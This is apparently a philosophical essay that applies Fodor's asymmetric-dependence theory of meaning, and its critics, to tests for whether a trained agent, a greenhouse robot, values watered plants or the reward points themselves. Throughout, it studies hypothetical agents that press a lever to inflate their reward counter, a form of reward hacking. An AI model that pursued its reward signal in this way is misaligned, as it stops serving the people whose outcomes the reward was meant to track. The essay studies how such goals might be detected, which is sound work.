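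An agent's first choice may also be only a guess. In the interview for Hear This Idea, Cohen considers a game in which an agent earns reward for reaching a star that is always on the right, until one day it is on the left. He thinks a capable agent should try whichever goal seems more plausible and immediately adjust to the reward it gets. Its first move would then show which hypothesis it found likelier, and its later moves would reflect what it had learned from the new rewards. If it received no more rewards, it might keep acting on the guess, and an observer could easily mistake this for a long-standing goal.

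Developers can make progress on this question with software agents because they can copy an agent before it learns the difference. They could show ten copies a watered plant with a broken sensor and another ten a lever that adds points to the counter. They would then give all twenty the same conflict trial, with no reward for either choice. If all twenty water the plant, something they shared before the lessons probably explains it. If the first ten water the plant and the other ten press the lever, the different lessons caused them to choose differently.

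Even twenty matching choices would show only that the original robot was disposed to *come* to want watered plants once it learned that plants and points could occur separately. They wouldn't prove that it already wanted them. Someone who has never heard of chess may be certain to love it once she learns the rules, but she doesn't want to play chess now. The bracelet owners' case seems different because they already had separate ideas of price and color, and only had to discover which one applied. The more the robot must learn before it can represent the plant separately from the point, the less its case resembles theirs.

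## Whether the asymmetry explains the goal or presupposes it

Suppose a clean test finds that the robot's pursuit of points depends on its pursuit of watered plants, and not the reverse. The obvious explanation is that the robot wants watered plants and believes that points lead to them. But if the robot's goal explains the dependence, the dependence can hardly be what gives the robot that goal. Critics raised the same objection to Fodor's theory of thought.

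### Why foxes would need dogs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the objection to Seager, Adams and Aizawa, Wallis, and Gibson, who published it between 1993 and 1996. The symbol "X" is some neurons firing, a chemical event that many things should be able to cause whether or not dogs do. Why, then, would foxes cause it only because dogs do? If we answer that "X" means dog, another symbol means fox, and we associate the two, we explain the dependence by what the symbols mean, when Fodor wanted to use the dependence to explain what they mean. *Information and Content*, a survey of such theories, summarizes Adams and Aizawa's charge as the claim that Fodor has the order of explanation backwards.

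Fodor has a partial answer. A fox at dusk sets off "X" because it looks like a dog, and we can explain this without mentioning meaning. But that kind of explanation doesn't work for the question "What sort of animal has the name Fido?", which doesn't look or sound like a dog and seems to bring dogs to mind only because the listener understands it.

Putnam finds a similar circle in the counterfactuals. In *A Theory of Reference*, he says that if someone asked him what would happen if cats didn't prompt the word "cat", he would ask what situation they had in mind. He could answer if they told him to suppose that the word referred to something else, but a theory of reference can't begin with that supposition. The supposition can also give the wrong result. Both soldiers and people pretending to be soldiers prompt the word "soldier". Putnam suggests that if pretenders didn't, this would almost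 certainly be because the word meant something else. In that case soldiers wouldn't prompt it either, so each connection would depend on the other. Fodor could imagine people who always recognize a pretender, but such a world seems very far from ours.

Even the law that dogs cause "X"s may presuppose meaning, since it holds only if other things are equal. According to *Information and Content*, which other things matter depends on what the symbol means. For example, people need a microscope to recognize a paramecium, a single-celled organism, but couldn't recognize an aardvark through one. Seager (1993), in *Fodor's Theory of Content*, concludes more broadly that the theory neither picks out the right cause of a symbol nor avoids making everything meaningful.

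### Two ways to refuse the question

Fodor had already answered a related worry in 1987. People detect protons using theories and instruments, so the process that connects protons with the symbol for them is full of inferences, and inferences involve meaning. Fodor replied that the symbol only has to track protons reliably, and that a theory can state this condition without describing how the tracking works. He could likewise say that his theory requires asymmetric dependence to exist but doesn't have to explain it.

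Cummins objects in *Covariance II* that Fodor's theory picks out the process without explaining it. He imagines someone who claims that a thing's temperature depends on how much caloric it contains. Asked what caloric is, this person points to a pan of water on a lit stove and says caloric is whatever the stove is increasing in the water. The answer isn't circular, but it doesn't tell us what caloric is. Cummins thinks Fodor's theory has the same fault, because it explains representation by a correlation that we can understand only if we already understand representation.

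Another reply is that the dependence has no deeper explanation. *Information and Content* reports that Fodor sometimes suggested this, and Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, quotes him as inclined to think that lawful relations between properties are "bedrock". This reply makes alleged counterexamples even harder to assess, and it is hard to believe about a robot. If the robot stops pressing the lever when it loses interest in plants, something in its program makes it stop, and an engineer could in principle find out what.

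### The circle in the greenhouse

Means–end reasoning explains the asymmetry in the greenhouse robot. If the robot desires plants with strength *a* and points with strength *b*, pressing the lever is worth *pa* + *b* − 0.1, where *p* is the chance that a point brings a plant water. The outcome agent's *b* is zero, so it stops pressing if *a* falls to zero.

This explanation of the dependence seems to need only arithmetic, but it also relies on what the numbers represent. An engineer who opened the robot's memory would find two unlabeled numbers, 1 and 0. The 1 counts as a desire for watered plants only because the program multiplies it by the robot's estimate of how many plants will gain water. That estimate is a belief about plants, and we would need another theory to explain why it is about plants rather than, for instance, camera images.

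The asymmetry therefore only indicates whether the robot wants plants or points for their own sake. It doesn't create the content of the robot's goal, because the robot's beliefs are already about plants and points. Someone willing to take the content of beliefs for granted could still accept this as an account of goals, but Fodor couldn't, because he was trying to explain content in general. *Mentalese semantics and the naturalized mind* likewise concludes that Fodor's theory presupposes what it should explain, but that beliefs and desires can survive within a broader naturalism than his.

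Even this more modest account has a problem. Suppose a robot wants plants and points equally, with weights (1, 1), but its program has a safety feature that sets *b* to zero whenever *a* is zero. If the robot lost its desire for plants, it would also lose its desire for points, but if it lost only its desire for points, it would go on watering. Its pursuit of points depends asymmetrically on its pursuit of plants, so according to the test, its goal is the outcome. Yet the robot plainly wants points for themselves, since it will press a lever that it knows will never water anything, because pressing is worth 0.9 to it.

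To exclude this robot, we would have to add that the dependence must arise because the robot wants the outcome and believes that reward leads to it. The account would then be correct but circular, since it would use the idea of wanting the outcome to explain what wanting the outcome is.

### Evidence of a goal

The asymmetry can still be good evidence of the goal. Spots are evidence of measles because measles causes spots, and a doctor who relies on them isn't presupposing measles. Similarly, if a robot wanted plants and believed that points lead to them, its pursuit of points would depend on its pursuit of plants. Finding that dependence is therefore a reason to think the robot has that desire and belief. The test works because the goal explains the dependence, so an experimenter can agree with the circularity objection on that point.

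The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Jason Bridges that helps to show how different the two uses are. Gold is the element with atomic number 79, so no mechanism gives gold that number. By the same reasoning, if being reliably caused by dogs is what it is for a symbol to mean dog, no mechanism can explain why symbols that mean dog are reliably caused by dogs. But causal theorists usually think that eyes and ears explain this. Robert Rupert replies that natural scientists don't appeal to what things consist in, so a theory of content doesn't need to either. Bridges's argument would apply to goals too. We can say that means–end reasoning makes robots with plants as a goal show the dependence if the dependence is only evidence of the goal, but not if having the goal *consists* in it.

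Cummins's criticism is also less of a problem for this use. He objects that Fodor has to evaluate his two counterfactuals by different rules, breaking a different link for each. He says this yields, at best, a technically defensible equivalence and not an explanation. An equivalence would give an experimenter much more than she needs.

Suppose half of all robots that press the lever want points only for the sake of plants. The asymmetry appears in 95% of these robots and in 10% of the others, perhaps because some of those have the odd safety feature. If a robot shows the asymmetry, the probability that it wants points only for the sake of plants rises from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. If the asymmetry appeared in 30% of the others, the probability would be 76%. The asymmetry is therefore stronger evidence when other designs produce it less often. The experimenter can make these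 false positives rarer by also changing the robot's beliefs. A robot with the safety feature keeps pressing after it learns that points never lead to water, which reveals its second desire.

To estimate such rates, we need agents whose goals we already know, and we can't use the test to identify them. Training agents to have known goals isn't easy either, as Højmark and colleagues found with their user-pleasing model. Treating the asymmetry as evidence avoids circularity, but we still need another account of what it is to have a goal.

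### A habit that outlives its reason

Does an agent that wants only the outcome have to show the asymmetry? Manfredi and Summerfield, who raised the corresponding question about thoughts, argue that the "disjunction problem" is a cluster of related problems that may need different solutions. A theory that dealt with error by describing ideal conditions would still have to explain robustness, the fact that many different things can prompt the same thought. According to *Information and Content*, they offer a counterexample to Fodor's account and conclude that asymmetric dependence can't be a general solution to robustness.

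Other critics have offered examples of robustness without asymmetric dependence. Seeing a glass of milk may make someone think of a cow, and Fodor treats this like mistaking a horse for a cow in the dark. Uslu (2024), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, reports an objection by Aytekin and Sayan. A horse prompts the thought because it looks like a cow, but milk does not, so breaking the connection between cows and the thought needn't break the connection between milk and the thought. Uslu replies that milk and cows have a historical connection, since we wouldn't know what cow's milk was if there were no cows. They do, but Fodor required the dependence to hold now. Milk could keep prompting the thought after cows had stopped doing so, just as Pavlov's bell may keep its effect after food has lost its own, and the thought would still be about a cow.

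Mariano describes a more unusual case, in which a person once saw the letters of "cow" carved into a tree, and trees now bring the word to mind through that memory. This connection doesn't depend on cows, but it is easier to dismiss than the milk case. Fodor could perhaps exclude it because the memory is of the letters, as Putnam excludes cases in which someone says "cat" only because they have seen the letters C-A-T.

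A robot's habits can become independent in the same way. Suppose the outcome agent pressed the lever for months while it believed the owner was tossing her coin. It then learns that she has stopped, but it keeps pressing. The implications of the dependence test depend on what sort of habit this is.

If seeing the lever always makes the robot press it, even when the robot knows the counter is broken, the habit is not a reward-directed disposition, because it does not depend on beliefs about points. The habit therefore doesn't count in the test, which correctly identifies the outcome as the goal.

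The harder case is a habit that does respond to beliefs about points. Suppose months of pressing have added 1 to the pull of any option the robot believes will earn a point immediately. It will press the lever, or a new button that does the same thing, but only while the counter works. But when it makes plans, it still counts only watered plants. Neither disposition depends on the other, so by the test the robot has two goals. In all four of the original trials, it acts just like a robot that wants plants and points equally, with weights (1, 1).

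The two robots differ when somebody offers to remove the pull of points. Suppose each expects ten conflict trials.

| | Outcome agent with the habit | Robot that wants both (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| What it does in each trial | Presses (0.9 against 0.8) | Presses (0.9 against 0.8) |
| Value of ten presses when it plans | −1 | 9 |
| Value of ten waterings when it plans | 8 | 8 |
| Does it accept the offer? | Yes, because it gains 9 | No, because it would lose 1 |

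So the test's verdict is wrong about the robot with the habit, at least if a goal is what an agent plans for. For someone who only wants to know what the robot will do this afternoon, the verdict is good enough, since both robots will be at the lever. The offer also has to come at a time when the habit costs something. In ordinary work, where every watering earns a point, the habit does no harm and the robot has no reason to give it up. (People are less tidy than this. A dieter may really want cake and also want to stop wanting it.)

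The mistake comes from an addition to Fodor's conditions. His conditions leave open what a symbol means if it fails them, but the test for goals also counts two independent dispositions as two goals. This was right for the vet whose symbol covers both dogs and foxes and for the greenhouse's mixed robots, but it is wrong for a habit that the agent would rather lose.

### Wanting what doesn't exist

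Fodor's 1990 conditions do not cover the fountain of youth or unicorns, because neither has ever caused a thought, yet people have looked for the fountain of youth. This is less of a problem for goals, because an agent can be disposed to do what it *believes* will bring about an outcome even if that outcome never occurs.

Broomhilda, the girl in Cummins's story, has only ever practiced on shrews and wouldn't recognize a mouse, but she knows that mice work in the tribe's potion and shrews don't. She would presumably stop chasing shrews if the tribe no longer needed a mouse, but she would still want a mouse if shrews turned out to be useless for practice. The test therefore correctly implies that she wants a mouse and chases shrews only as a means.

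But this relies on her having beliefs about mice, and it is hard to say what makes a belief be about something the believer has never met. Lynne Rudder Baker's objection to Fodor, which Uslu describes, concerns unicorns and "shunicorns", small horned zebras that look just like unicorns. Neither exists. Baker argues that nothing makes a world where only unicorns cause the symbol "unicorn" nearer to ours than one where only shunicorns do. Either each connection depends on the other or neither does, and in both cases the theory can't explain why the symbol means unicorn.

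Fodor answers that "unicorn" is a complex symbol that combines horse and horn, both of which exist. Baker objects that on another planet where unicorns do exist, someone's otherwise identical symbol might be simple. Uslu sees no difficulty in the same symbol having different semantic properties in two people. Fodor's answer works well for Broomhilda, who can think of a mouse as whatever small animal the potion needs. It also suggests how to find out what a unicorn hunter wants. We could show him a shunicorn, let him start celebrating, and then point out that it is a zebra. If he goes back to looking, he wanted a unicorn. The answer works less well for Putnam's example of witches, because Putnam doubts that the idea of real magic makes sense, and a situation that makes no sense can't settle a counterfactual.

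Angela Mendelovici raises a related problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls reliable misrepresentation. If nothing in the world is really colored, as some philosophers think, our color experiences are always wrong, although the same surfaces reliably cause them. In that case, no law connects red things with the symbol "red", so the other connections have nothing to depend on. Mendelovici argues that a theory of content must at least allow such cases. People who think of heaviness as something a boulder has in itself, wherever it is, might infer that the boulder would be just as hard to lift on the moon. Their mistake is reasonable if they are thinking of intrinsic heaviness, which nothing has, so we can explain their inference only by attributing that thought to them. Marc Artiga has defended theories based on biological function against her examples, and she has replied.

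A goal can involve the same kind of mistake. Suppose a robot wants its plants to be contented and believes that watering a plant makes it permanently contented. No plant is ever contented. On its first round of the greenhouse, this robot behaves like one that wants wet soil, but a week later the soil is dry and the robot doesn't come back. Its absence makes sense only if its goal is something it has never brought about. The dependence test can identify this goal, because the robot would stop watering if it learned that wet plants aren't contented. An experimenter who considered only wet plants and points as possible goals would miss it.

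Fodor can also reply to all these cases that his conditions are only sufficient. The encyclopedia accepts the reply in principle but says it can look ad hoc for unicorns, which, unlike numbers, would be physical things if they existed. But if the conditions are only sufficient, someone testing an agent can't conclude from a missing asymmetry that the agent wants reward for its own sake.

A missing asymmetry can still be evidence, though, that a robot doesn't want points only for the sake of plants. Under the earlier assumptions, 5% of the robots that want points only for that reason lack the asymmetry, as do 90% of the others, so a robot without it has only about a 5% chance of wanting points just for the plants. But if habits were common enough that 40% of the first group lacked the asymmetry, the chance would be 0.40/(0.40 + 0.90), or about 31%.
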